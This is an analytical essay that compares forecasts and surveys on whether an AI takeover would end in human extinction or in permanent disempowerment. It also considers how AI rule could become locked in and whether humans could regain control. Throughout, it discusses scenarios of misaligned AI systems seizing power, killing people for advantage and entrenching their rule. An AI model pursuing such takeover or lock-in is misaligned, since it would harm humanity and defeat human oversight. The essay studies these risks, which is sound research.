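Greenblatt's calculation depends almost entirely on the 85 percent chance he gives to a weak motive to keep humans alive. One reader of his notes would put it at 10 to 15 percent at most. If it were 15 percent and the rest of the calculation stayed the same, the chance that a weak motive saves people would fall from 68 to 12 percent, and extinction would become the usual result of a takeover.

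Soares's essay argues that AI systems completely indifferent to humans would not spare them. The systems would want the energy in plants and animals, and even if they left those alone, the Earth would freeze once they enclosed or dismantled the sun. Humans who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival, and Soares thinks the systems would find it easier to take humans apart than to watch them forever. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically when cars arrived. Horses are still around because some people enjoy having them. He thinks getting an AI to care about humans even slightly, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

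Christiano replied that Soares needed to put numbers on the argument. He guessed that killing humans would give AI systems only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of what humanity has is about $100 a year, and people would readily spend far more to protect the environment, help aliens or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Even a slight preference for or against human survival would therefore outweigh the gain in resources. Christiano could see an argument for lowering the chance that AI cares a little to 50 percent, but not to 10 percent.

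He still thought a takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions, mainly for reasons other than indifference. AI systems at war with one another might kill humans to gain a few days' head start, because the winner could get a much larger share of everything. Weak systems might carry out threats or kill people they couldn't otherwise control. Others might dislike humans, or want the Earth in particular for a giant datacentre.

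Another commenter replied that AI systems could prevent people from building a rival without killing them, because several superintelligent police officers for every human would require few resources compared with feeding the humans.

Soares's reply moved the disagreement away from the resources needed to keep humans alive. He thought it moderately likely that AI systems would care a tiny bit about something *like* humans, but expected them to build an improved imitation instead of keeping the originals. People who try to preserve nature might likewise end up redesigning it to remove wild animals' suffering, until little of the original was left. Greenblatt found it fairly natural for AI systems to respect what existing people want, including a wish not to be uploaded, when this takes so few resources. He noted that humans probably wouldn't kill a planet of aliens just to gain one more galaxy.

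Some of Greenblatt's readers doubted that an AI would spare humans just because doing so would take a tiny fraction of its resources. A billionth of the reachable universe is still several galaxies, each with a hundred billion or so stars. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might slightly prefer a living Earth to a dead one but prefer an extra galaxy to either. Greenblatt agreed that this would be true of AI systems that care only about how all matter ends up arranged. He had in mind a different kind of caring, in which an agent sets aside a small part of whatever it has, however rich it becomes. Human generosity often works like this, but the two sides can't settle whether AI systems would learn it from human data.

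Human behaviour is a mixed precedent for how an AI might treat humanity. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* recalled Yudkowsky's point that leaving the Earth enough sunlight would be to an AI what a few dollars are to a billionaire, and that billionaires don't hand you a few dollars. Nesov answered that there are too many such requests for any billionaire to grant them all. Humanity as a whole is much harder to overlook than one stranger asking for money, and an AI could actually spare the resources to save it.

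Greenblatt thinks AI systems could have a weak motive to keep humans alive. He attributes roughly 60 percent of the chance of such a motive to trade and 40 percent to AI systems caring about humans for their own reasons. Aliens who care about species like ours might offer AI systems something in exchange for keeping humans alive. Distant beings who never make contact might do the same through acausal trade, in which each side acts on a prediction of what the other would do in return. Soares finds these deals too specific to deserve a high probability. He also expects that most would involve what people ordinarily call death, such as storing scans of human brains and selling them to aliens billions of years later. Greenblatt also counts a scan that nobody ever runs as death, but he expects some people to remain alive in the ordinary sense after most takeovers.

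Both men think the answer should make little difference to how seriously people take AI risk. Christiano says the same, since he considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent. But the answer matters more to anyone who cares mostly about people now alive, because it concerns whether a takeover would probably kill those people.

### Losing control without a takeover

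Nesov thinks AI development will probably leave humans alive but without control, with or without a takeover. In a comment from early 2026, he put extinction at 15 to 30 percent and guessed that permanent disempowerment makes up about 90 percent of the rest. That works out to a 63 to 77 percent chance of permanent disempowerment and a 7 to 9 percent chance of anything better.

Nesov was answering someone who put misaligned takeover at about 40 percent. He asked how much of the other 60 percent would leave humans with galaxies and how much with "a few 'server racks'". The other person replied that AI systems could gain nearly all resources through wages and trade without this being a takeover, but thought such an outcome too unlikely to affect the overall picture. In the formula, that person sets g close to zero, while g could be a large part of Nesov's estimate.

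Nesov would judge whether people have been permanently disempowered by checking whether individual humans end up with at least a star each, or the equivalent in computing power, for much longer than trillions of years. By that standard, a peaceful and prosperous future in which each person owns a large house counts as permanent disempowerment. He doesn't think it matters how AI systems come to own everything. With much more capable AI systems around, every election, contract and property right could remain formally intact while the AI economy outgrew the human one until people's share was negligible.

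One objector to the breakdown asked why AI systems would be kind enough to keep everybody alive but not kind enough to let them live for a very long time or have a decent share of the stars. The objector expected the future to end up reliably in either extinction or utopia, and wouldn't consider it a tragedy if humans got only 10 percent of the galaxy. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise called the balance very fragile, saying that humans would die out if AI systems valued them a little less, and that the systems would share power if they valued humans a little more.

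Nesov replied that AI systems are on course to become something like strange artificial people, about as well aligned with humans as humans are with one another. Nesov expects that they wouldn't want to kill anyone, but also wouldn't give up 10 percent of the universe, or even 1 percent, just because humans were here first. This fits how people tend to treat weaker groups after taking their land. Those groups often survive on a small part of it. It is less clear why the share should be so tiny when giving up 1 percent would still leave AI systems with almost everything. Even a thousandth would give humans about 4 million galaxies, many times what Nesov's own test requires.

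### Estimates that put several outcomes together

Some breakdowns do not treat survival without control as a separate category. Levin, replying to Greenblatt's notes, gave a 29 percent chance of either extinction or a tiny fraction of humanity being kept alive in zoo-like conditions. He gave an 8 percent chance of a superintelligence killing between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance of it killing fewer than 1 percent.

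Levin expects either very few people to die or nearly everyone. If people saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would fight back, and would either stop the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. Societies also tend to absorb damage until their defences fail, after which deaths rise steeply, as they do in a pandemic once hospitals are full. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill just half the passengers. The comparison is suggestive, but an AI, unlike a crashing airliner, chooses how many people to kill.

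He says that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average. His other figures reproduce this if the 29 and 8 percent are all takeovers, the 63 percent contains none, and the middle group loses about half its people:

(29 + 4) / 37 = 0.89

On that reading, Levin gives almost no probability to a bloodless takeover. His 63 percent would still include a gradual loss of control in which nobody dies, together with flourishing. Survival without control could therefore appear in all three of his categories: as a zoo in the worst, as the survivors of a massacre in the middle one, and as comfortable custody in the best. Its total probability can't be worked out from his figures. Grouping extinction with the zoo makes sense for counting deaths, but it hides the difference that matters in most of the published rankings.

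In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book from early 2026, a self-described optimist put the chance of misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone" at 2.6 percent. The reviewer multiplied the probabilities of five steps:

- Humans build superintelligence (90 percent).
- It isn't aligned by default (30 percent).
- Nobody solves alignment in time (30 percent).
- No smaller disaster leads to a ban first (slightly less than even).
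- The AI is able to kill everyone (80 percent).

Elsewhere the reviewer calls the same 2.6 percent the chance of extinction. It can't be the chance of both takeover and extinction unless every takeover kills everyone, and the last step only covers whether the AI could do so. Applying Greenblatt's 25 percent would split the figure into about 0.65 percent for extinction and 1.95 percent for survival without control. The reviewer also gave about 8 percent to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, again without separating the two. *Levels of Doom* explains why people easily combine these outcomes when they argue. Someone who is mainly worried about extinction may defend the broader claim about existential risk, even though the audience may not mind disempowerment.

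Two published numbers sometimes allow a rough separation of extinction from other kinds of doom. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of about 12 percent on a podcast and put extinction by 2050 at 9 percent or more. That leaves at most 3 points for all other kinds of doom, including extinction after 2050. A listener who put doom at 60 percent and extinction by 2050 at 10 percent thought Buterin was much too confident that doom would mean a quick extinction. Extinction by 2050 makes up at least three quarters of Buterin's p(doom), compared with a sixth of the listener's. The listener's other 50 points could include a lot of survival without control, later extinction, or both.

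### The estimates on one scale

The table converts each estimate into overall probabilities where possible. Greenblatt's estimates assume a takeover, so his row uses the 40 percent chance of takeover given by the person Nesov was answering. The last column shows survival without control as a share of the combined probability of survival without control and extinction, excluding deaths unrelated to takeover.

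| Forecaster | Extinction | Survival without control | Survivors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Up to 11% from takeover, and up to 9% from other causes | 11–22% | At least half |
| Commenter on Christiano's figures | 15–20% | 10–15% | A third to a half |
| Soares and Bensinger | Cannot be converted: the bins ignore whether humans survive | Cannot be converted | Cannot be converted |
| Greenblatt | 10%, if takeover is 40% likely | 30%, if takeover is 40% likely | 75%, whatever the chance of takeover |
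| Nesov | 15–30% | 63–77%, including peaceful loss of control | 68–84% |
| Levin | Cannot be converted: at most 29%, including zoo-like survival | Cannot be converted: spread over all three categories | Cannot be converted |
| Reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Cannot be separated: about 11% for both outcomes together | Cannot be separated | Cannot be separated |
| Buterin | At least 9% by 2050 | At most 3% | At most a quarter |

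## How surveys and forecasting studies group the outcomes

Surveys reach many more people than the few forecasters who have published breakdowns, but they rarely give a separate figure for survival without control. Some questions combine it with extinction, and others count it only if enough people die or live badly. Median answers range from 0.12 percent to about 70 percent, partly because the surveys asked different groups of people and partly because the questions covered different outcomes.

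### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine respondents agreed to have their answers published. Their median answer was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and nine people gave 70 percent or more.

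On a plain reading of the question, keeping humans in permanent, comfortable custody counts just as much as everyone dying. The question doesn't mention AI, so a nuclear war that killed everyone would also count, and a permanent human dictatorship might.

The respondents' comments show that they differed on which outcomes to count. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and said this might not make the future bad. Another did not count futures in which human preferences, after reflection, keep a major influence, even if humans as they exist today are gone. A third counted disempowerment only if few or no human values survived, which excludes deliberately handing power to AI successors that keep many of those values.

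Most people at the summit had already decided that existential risk deserved their attention, which probably raises the figure. One critic argued that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular cluster of views, given them memos promoting those views and then polled them. The critic guessed that this cluster represents about 30 percent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed that the invitations favoured the cluster but doubted that the memos had much effect, because many attendees had probably answered before reading them.

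Another critic listed five groups with different outlooks, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. One attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented. Inviting more people from the five groups wouldn't necessarily lower the median, since the campaigners would presumably give higher figures and many of the academics lower ones.

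### What AI researchers were asked

The largest survey of AI researchers is the one that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, they contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 replied, or 15 percent. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity:

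- extremely good, with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example
- on balance good
- more or less neutral
- on balance bad
- extremely bad, with human extinction as the example

Respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 9 percent, and 38 percent of respondents gave them at least 10 percent. Survival without control has no fixed place on this scale, so one researcher could call a well-run human reserve "on balance good" while another put it in the bottom category with extinction.

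Each respondent also received one of three questions that mention disempowerment. The most general, which 1,321 people answered, was about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was again 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent, and 47 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent.

The word "similarly" makes the answer depend on the respondent's values. In the earlier example, Ana values custodial survival at 90 and Ben values it at 2, on a scale where extinction is 0 and flourishing is 100. Suppose that both expect a 5 percent chance of extinction and a 20 percent chance of permanent custody. Ana considers custody far less severe than extinction, so she answers 5 percent. Ben considers the two about equally severe, so he answers 25 percent. The question from the summit's organisers left out the comparison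 with extinction, so both should answer it with 25 percent.

Grace and colleagues found that answers to the disempowerment questions were close to those for "extremely bad" outcomes. They suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind were extinction or something comparable. The medians support this better than the means do, but neither shows how respondents divided their probability between extinction and comparable outcomes.

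One of the other versions counted only disasters caused by humans' inability to control AI. Such disasters can't be more likely than AI-caused disasters of every kind, yet 51 percent of the 661 people who received this version put the chance at 10 percent or more, compared with 47 percent for the general question. The difference is small enough to be random. Wording can have a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two ways of asking. The estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds for unlikely events.

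The researchers also rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In one, AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce humans' role in making decisions. This is the closest the survey came to a separate question about losing control. Among the 1,345 people who rated the scenarios, it came tenth, just above people struggling to find meaning in their lives after near-full automation. False information such as deepfakes came first. But a scenario can get a low rating because it seems unlikely, harmless or more than thirty years away.

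People with a strong interest in the subject probably didn't dominate the sample. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50. About 10 percent of respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities for extremely bad outcomes. Industry researchers and highly cited researchers were less likely to reply, though Grace and colleagues found no sign of a strong participation bias.

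These answers are now three years old. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer ones in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results of a 2024 round should be out soon. Her organisation, AI Impacts, had not posted any on its blog by January 2026. The median for "extremely bad" was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so there is little reason to expect a big change.

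### The same wording with other respondents

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience of a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* almost the same question. Of roughly 180 people there, 89 answered both before and after the talk. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent.

These figures differ hugely from the researchers' 5 percent for several reasons. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Kestin and Soares also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and had them choose from seven ranges instead of filling in a blank. Soares argued in the talk that advanced AI threatens extinction, but the increase doesn't show that he persuaded people of this in particular. Some may have raised their answers because they came to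 think that humans would survive under AI rule.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) reports how 241 language models answered the exact question that surveyed researchers had answered. The models' median answer was 10 percent. Ninety percent of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, while 90 percent of the researchers answered between 0 and 70 percent. About 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo published polls and other human writing. If so, they aren't independent evidence, and they share the question's ambiguity. Kauk also asked for the most likely cause, and 88 percent of answers named loss of control over AI, which doesn't indicate whether anyone would survive.

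### Catastrophe defined by population and output

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a much smaller study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, has the most precise definitions. In April and May 2023, the researchers brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The eleven sceptics included two experts in the field and nine superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. The eleven concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

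Rosenberg and colleagues counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe if humanity went extinct, or if one of two conditions began before 2100 and lasted continuously for at least a million years:

- world output below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars
- a human population below one million

During the study, the concerned group's median probability for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The study recruited people because they disagreed, so these medians don't represent expert opinion as a whole.

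Under this definition, keeping a few hundred people as specimens for a million years would be an existential catastrophe, but keeping ten billion prosperous captives would not. The second case depends on whose output counts. For a separate question about economic growth, the study excluded production by AI that humans don't control. If the same rule applied here, ten billion people who lived entirely on what their keepers made would have almost no output of their own, so their captivity would also count as an existential catastrophe.

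At one participant's suggestion, the study also collected probabilities for a wider set of outcomes by 2100. "Powerful AI" means AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas. Well-being is people's rating of their own lives, from 0 to 10, in the median country. That rating was 5.7 for 2020 to 2022. The last column gives an assessment of whether each category could include survival without control.

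| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Survival without control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% | No |
| Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% | No |
| Powerful AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | No |
| Population falls below half its 2023 level, without extinction | 5% | 1% | Possibly |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% | Possibly |
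| Powerful AI in use, well-being 4 to 8 | 10% | 25.5% | Possibly |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because humans use AI to do harm | 2% | 4% | Unlikely |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because of AI without human direction | 1% | 2.5% | Possibly |
| Powerful AI exists but is not widely used | 4% | 20.4% | Unlikely |
| No powerful AI | 12% | 10% | No |
| Other | 4% | 1% | Unclear |

The best outcome in the table, with well-being above 8, could be flourishing or a benevolent AI dictatorship. Nobody had to say which.

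Participants then estimated the chance of any of six bad outcomes over the next thousand years: the three kinds of extinction, the fall in population and the two kinds of low well-being. The medians were 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics, much closer than the 20 and 0.12 percent for the original definition by 2100. Most of the narrowing came from adding outcomes rather than years. For all six outcomes by 2100, the medians were 35 and 7.6 percent, which reduced the ratio between the groups from about 170 to less than five. The longer period reduced it further to 1.3.

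The two groups' totals are similar, but their main fears differ. Up to 2100, extinction makes up about two thirds of the concerned group's total for the six outcomes, but less than 1 percent of the sceptics' total. The sceptics worried mostly about people living badly, especially because other people had used AI to do harm. Even this wider list of outcomes omits custodial survival, in which people live comfortably under AI rule.

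Rosenberg and colleagues asked about power separately. Participants gave the year by which they expected AI to have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 in the sceptical group, where three of the eleven participants answered "never".

Together with the table, this gives a rough minimum for the probability the concerned group assigned to people surviving after they lose their dominance. Someone who held all the group's median views would think AI more likely than not to be the main force by 2045, but would put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 15.5 percent. That leaves at least 34 percent for futures in which AI is the main force and humans are still alive. The bad outcomes that people survive add up to only 8 percent, so in most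 of these futures people would rate their lives as tolerable or better.

However, not all of those futures are survival without control. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the study's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* by Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024), asked whether the question about power covers people who defer to AI advisers that truly represent their interests, or who gradually turn themselves into AI. He also thought the study's focus on extinction might be misleading, because he considered extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. Jhrosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

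### Panels from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that closed in June 2026. In that survey, a catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period were dead by the end of it. The median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 a 2 percent chance if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and a 10 percent chance if AI progressed rapidly and could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

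An AI takeover that killed no one wouldn't count, however miserable people were afterwards, but a pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity would, even if the survivors rebuilt everything within decades. The panel considered loss of control to human rulers but was not asked a matching question about rule by AI systems. The median expert gave roughly a 25 percent chance that, with rapid progress, two more of the world's ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040.

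In an earlier wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts forecast the size of AI's impact by 2040. On average, they gave an 11 percent chance to the top level, an impact comparable to the rise of humans. Separately, 57.5 percent of them expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. Someone who expected a kind AI to take over the country could choose the top level for impact and "very positive" for its effect.

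This table applies the main definitions to five cases, leaving aside their time limits.

| Case | Summit, 2026 | AI researchers, 2023 | Existential catastrophe, 2023 | Six bad outcomes, 2023 | Expert panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI quickly kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI quickly kills all but a few hundred people and keeps them forever | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
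| AI takes over bloodlessly and ten billion people live well forever | Yes | Depends on the respondent's values | No, if AI output counts | No | No |
| AI takes over bloodlessly and ten billion people live miserably forever | Yes | Probably | No, if AI output counts | Yes | No |
| An AI-designed pandemic kills a fifth of humanity, and the survivors recover | No | No | No | No | Yes |

### Two ways to divide 25 percent

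Suppose the answer to a merged question is 25 percent, as it was at the summit, and the other 75 percent is flourishing. That 25 percent could be mostly extinction or mostly permanent custody. The table compares the two cases, using Ana's and Ben's values and a population of eight billion. Expected losses are in points on their scales, out of 100.

| | 20% extinction, 5% custody | 5% extinction, 20% custody |
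|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1.6 billion | 400 million |
| Expected loss for Ana | 20.5 | 7 |
| Expected loss for Ben | 24.9 | 24.6 |

The split hardly changes Ben's expected loss, but Ana's is nearly three times as high when most of the 25 points are extinction. If all 25 points came from takeovers, Greenblatt's estimate that a quarter of takeovers end in extinction would put the figures near the right-hand column. But the summit's results don't show whether its respondents would agree with him.

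A survey could separate the outcomes with a few more questions:

1. How likely is it that no humans will be alive in 2100?
2. If humans are alive, how likely is it that they can no longer collectively overrule AI systems on major decisions?
3. In how many of those cases did people hand over power willingly, to AI systems that still act on their wishes?
4. If humans have lost control, what share of the population died as a result?
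5. Would most of the survivors, knowing all the facts, prefer to be alive?
6. How likely are they ever to regain control, and what share of resources do they have in the meantime?
7. If extinction is worth 0 and flourishing 100, what is a comfortable life under permanent AI rule worth?

Answers to the last question would distinguish Ana from Ben, and respondents should answer it separately so that their values don't affect their probabilities. An even easier improvement would be to keep the 2023 study's outcome table and ask how likely AI systems are to be in charge in each outcome that people survive.

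Splitting a question can also change the total. In the concerned group, the medians for the six bad outcomes by 2100 add up to 23.5 percent, but the median estimate for the chance of any of them happening was 35 percent. Medians don't have to add up, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. Researchers could test whether the extra detail changes people's answers by giving a random half of the sample the merged question and the other half the separate questions.

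## Whether lost control can be regained

None of these surveys asked whether people who lose control to AI systems might later regain it. That possibility strengthens the case for ranking survival above extinction, and how likely it is depends on what people would need to recover.

### Three kinds of recovery

People might regain self-government, running their own communities without AI systems overruling them on human affairs. They might regain the power to direct the wider future, including what AI systems do far from any human settlement. Or they might get back land, energy and star systems that AI systems have already claimed.

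A group can regain some kinds of control without regaining others. Many Indigenous nations in North America govern some of their own affairs today, but they have not recovered most of their land or gained the power to direct the countries around them. Kulveit and colleagues similarly write that Indigenous artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, yet their cultures remain marginal within modern states.

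Self-government is the easiest thing for AI systems to return, and people on the undisturbed reserve that Nesov imagines would have something like it from the start. But self-government doesn't include control over the large-scale course of the future. Humans have never fully controlled that course. Nobody decided that farming would replace foraging, for instance. Regaining control would therefore only require restoring the rough, collective influence that people had before.

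Resources may be the hardest to recover. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates that sending small probes at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it would probably take a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. Each probe could carry an AI system and tiny robots, which would build an industrial base on arrival and then a radio telescope array to receive further instructions. AI systems could therefore send probes almost everywhere soon after a takeover.

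The probes would take much longer to arrive. If humans regained control of the Earth after 2,500 years, the probes would have travelled less than 2,500 light years and reached only a small part of the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years across. But human probes launched at that point could hardly overtake ones already moving at nearly the speed of light. Whether humans had lost those stars would depend on how the AI systems had programmed the probes. The Earth's new government could redirect probes designed to wait for its orders, but not probes with fixed goals.

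### How AI rule could become permanent

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could keep a set of values in force for as long as civilisation lasts. They consider a feature of the world locked in once its long-run fate goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. By this definition, human powerlessness could be locked in even if no particular ruler was. For example, AI governments might replace one another for a million years without humans ever returning to power.

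MacAskill draws on their work and adds several mechanisms of his own. Together, the mechanisms remove most of the reasons regimes have changed in the past.

| What usually changes a regime | How advanced AI could prevent it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | AI systems can copy themselves onto new hardware, and human rulers could upload their minds or stop ageing |
| Successors have different values | Rulers can choose the preferences of the AI systems, and perhaps the people, who come after them |
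| Subjects revolt | Machines replace the soldiers and police who might refuse orders |
| Rivals invade | One power rules everywhere, or defence is so much easier than attack that borders never move |
| Inventions upset the balance of power | At technological maturity, nothing important remains to be invented |
| Rulers make mistakes or suffer disasters | Better forecasts prevent most mistakes, and better technology limits floods, droughts and disease |

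A world government that wanted its constitution to last forever could train an AI system to understand and enforce it, and give that system authority over every military and police robot. It could store copies of the system in several places, so that no single accident could destroy them all. As the working copies learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the US Supreme Court needs to interpret the Constitution. AI systems that had seized power could use the same method.

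Revolt may not threaten a ruler who can design the next generation. MacAskill thinks people usually picture a dictatorship whose subjects secretly hate it, but such a ruler could make everyone sincerely want to obey. The regime would need no surveillance, and nobody in it would be trying to regain control.

A regime doesn't need all of these technologies on its first day. MacAskill suggests that rulers who were secure for 10 years could use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, then use those 20 years to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the regime has a 5 percent chance of falling in the first period, and the chance halves each period after that. Its chance of ever falling is then about 10 percent. If the risk stayed at 5 percent, the regime would almost certainly fall eventually.

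MacAskill expects events this century to remove only about a third of the uncertainty (strictly, the variance) about how good the future will be. He attributes most of this reduction to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

Nesov's argument in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* depends more on physics than on politics. He argues that a small allotment of matter would permanently limit human growth, because once technology is mature, no invention will let people get more out of the same matter.

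Distance may eventually make the cap irreversible. The expansion of the universe is pulling clusters of galaxies apart, and in the very distant future only galaxies in the same cluster will be able to communicate. If AI systems changed their minds at that point, they could share their own cluster with the humans in it but could not hand over any others. Nesov thinks humanity could wait 1,000 years before building superintelligence and still end up with far more than a small allotment. However, waiting becomes harmful when a rival on the same planet is claiming everything in the meantime.

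### Doubts about permanent stability

Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" essays relied partly on the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called this one of the weakest parts of his argument. He described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and said it was backed by some informal notes by Riedel but no in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel later helped write, fills some of that gap, but it argues mainly that lock-in is technically possible, which is a separate question from whether anyone would choose it and what they would have to give up.

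The economist Robin Hanson doubts that living forever would keep anyone's values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it changes and decays. He adds that immortality doesn't bring power over everyone else, since many immortal beings could keep competing. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument about lock-in needs a single AI system that quickly outgrows the rest of the world, which he considers unlikely.

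Reloading an original copy answers part of this objection. Firms drift partly because their founders leave and nobody can ask them what they meant, whereas an AI regime could ask the original copy. But that copy would also have the original's blind spots. Suppose a regime exists to create happy minds, and one of its AI systems finds a persuasive argument that a new kind of mind would be just as happy with half the resources. If the argument rests on a mistake that all the regime's systems make, the systems that check it will approve it, and the regime will fill the galaxy with minds that aren't happy at all. The regime could reduce this risk by having many different systems test each argument, but it might have to forbid philosophical reasoning altogether to eliminate the risk.

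Hanson adds that any power ruling the Earth would probably face competition from alien civilisations in about a billion years. That is a good reason not to call the loss of control permanent, but it offers little comfort to people living under such a power before then.

These objections are reasons to expect a particular AI regime to end eventually, but not to expect humans to replace it. Power could pass from one group of AI systems to another indefinitely, and each new group might not keep humans alive. Instability could therefore raise the chance of extinction as well as the chance that humans regain control.

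### Possible routes back

Humans could regain control most easily if AI systems returned it. Developers could give an AI government a fixed term, after which people would vote on whether to keep it. MacAskill includes "explicitly temporary commitments" among his proposals for keeping humanity's options open. A fixed term works only if the AI systems and all their successors still respect it when it expires, and if people are then able to take over. But developers who can build an AI system that reliably gives up power on schedule have already solved much of the alignment problem. Fixed terms are therefore more useful when people hand over power deliberately than when AI systems seize it.

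AI rulers with no fixed term might still decide to step down. MacAskill allows that a human dictator could later cede power or reflect on what is worth doing, and an AI ruler might do the same if it cared about people's wishes. But power is useful for almost any goal, which gives rulers a reason to keep it, and a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments. Rulers who can edit their own minds could also adopt preferences that resist change, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher and to keep that wish. Even a ruler who relented might return only self-government, a small concession, and keep control of the galaxies.

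Humans could also gain power if AI systems split into factions that needed allies. Weaker groups have often won rights this way. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical argument that states became more responsive to their people because they needed taxes, workers and soldiers. To gain power this way, humans would need something that could give one AI faction an advantage over another, such as factories or legal authority.

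Nesov describes a period in which humans might be able to regain control. The first AI systems to surpass humans might worry that a superintelligence would not share their aims, and influential factions could enforce a pause on building one, perhaps for decades. During that pause, AI systems would not yet have an overwhelming advantage over humans who had AI systems of their own. One commenter thought such a pause unlikely and expected these systems to favour faster progress. But Nesov also thinks a conflict would favour the AI systems, because they think faster, can copy themselves and can combine what the copies learn. Rival AI factions also might not need humans. MacAskill suggests that two powers could guarantee a treaty by building it into all their military and police AI and letting each side verify the result. Two AI factions could settle their differences in the same way.

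For humans to regain control if an AI regime broke down, the failure would have to end the regime's power but leave people with food, electricity and the skills to run things. Those skills might not last. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in human abilities that they think AI will soon replace. After five centuries in custody, perhaps nobody would know how to operate a power grid, so a collapse that might have freed people in the first decade could by then cause them to starve.

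Outside agents, such as aliens who sympathised with humans, could offer AI systems something in return for human freedom. Such agents would have to exist, have something the AI systems want, and care about human control rather than mere survival. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because AI systems would give up far less by keeping humans alive than by sharing power with them, so outside agents could secure human survival alone by offering much less. Freeing humans by force is no more promising, because Nesov expects that by the time two expanding civilisations meet, both will have mature technology and neither will have a technical edge.

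Finally, humans could enhance themselves until they were as capable as the AI systems ruling them. They would need permission, a lot of matter and enough time to catch up. Nesov's cap blocks this route, and if AI systems lifted it, he would no longer call the situation disempowerment. Enhancement would therefore be a sign that AI systems had never imposed permanent disempowerment.

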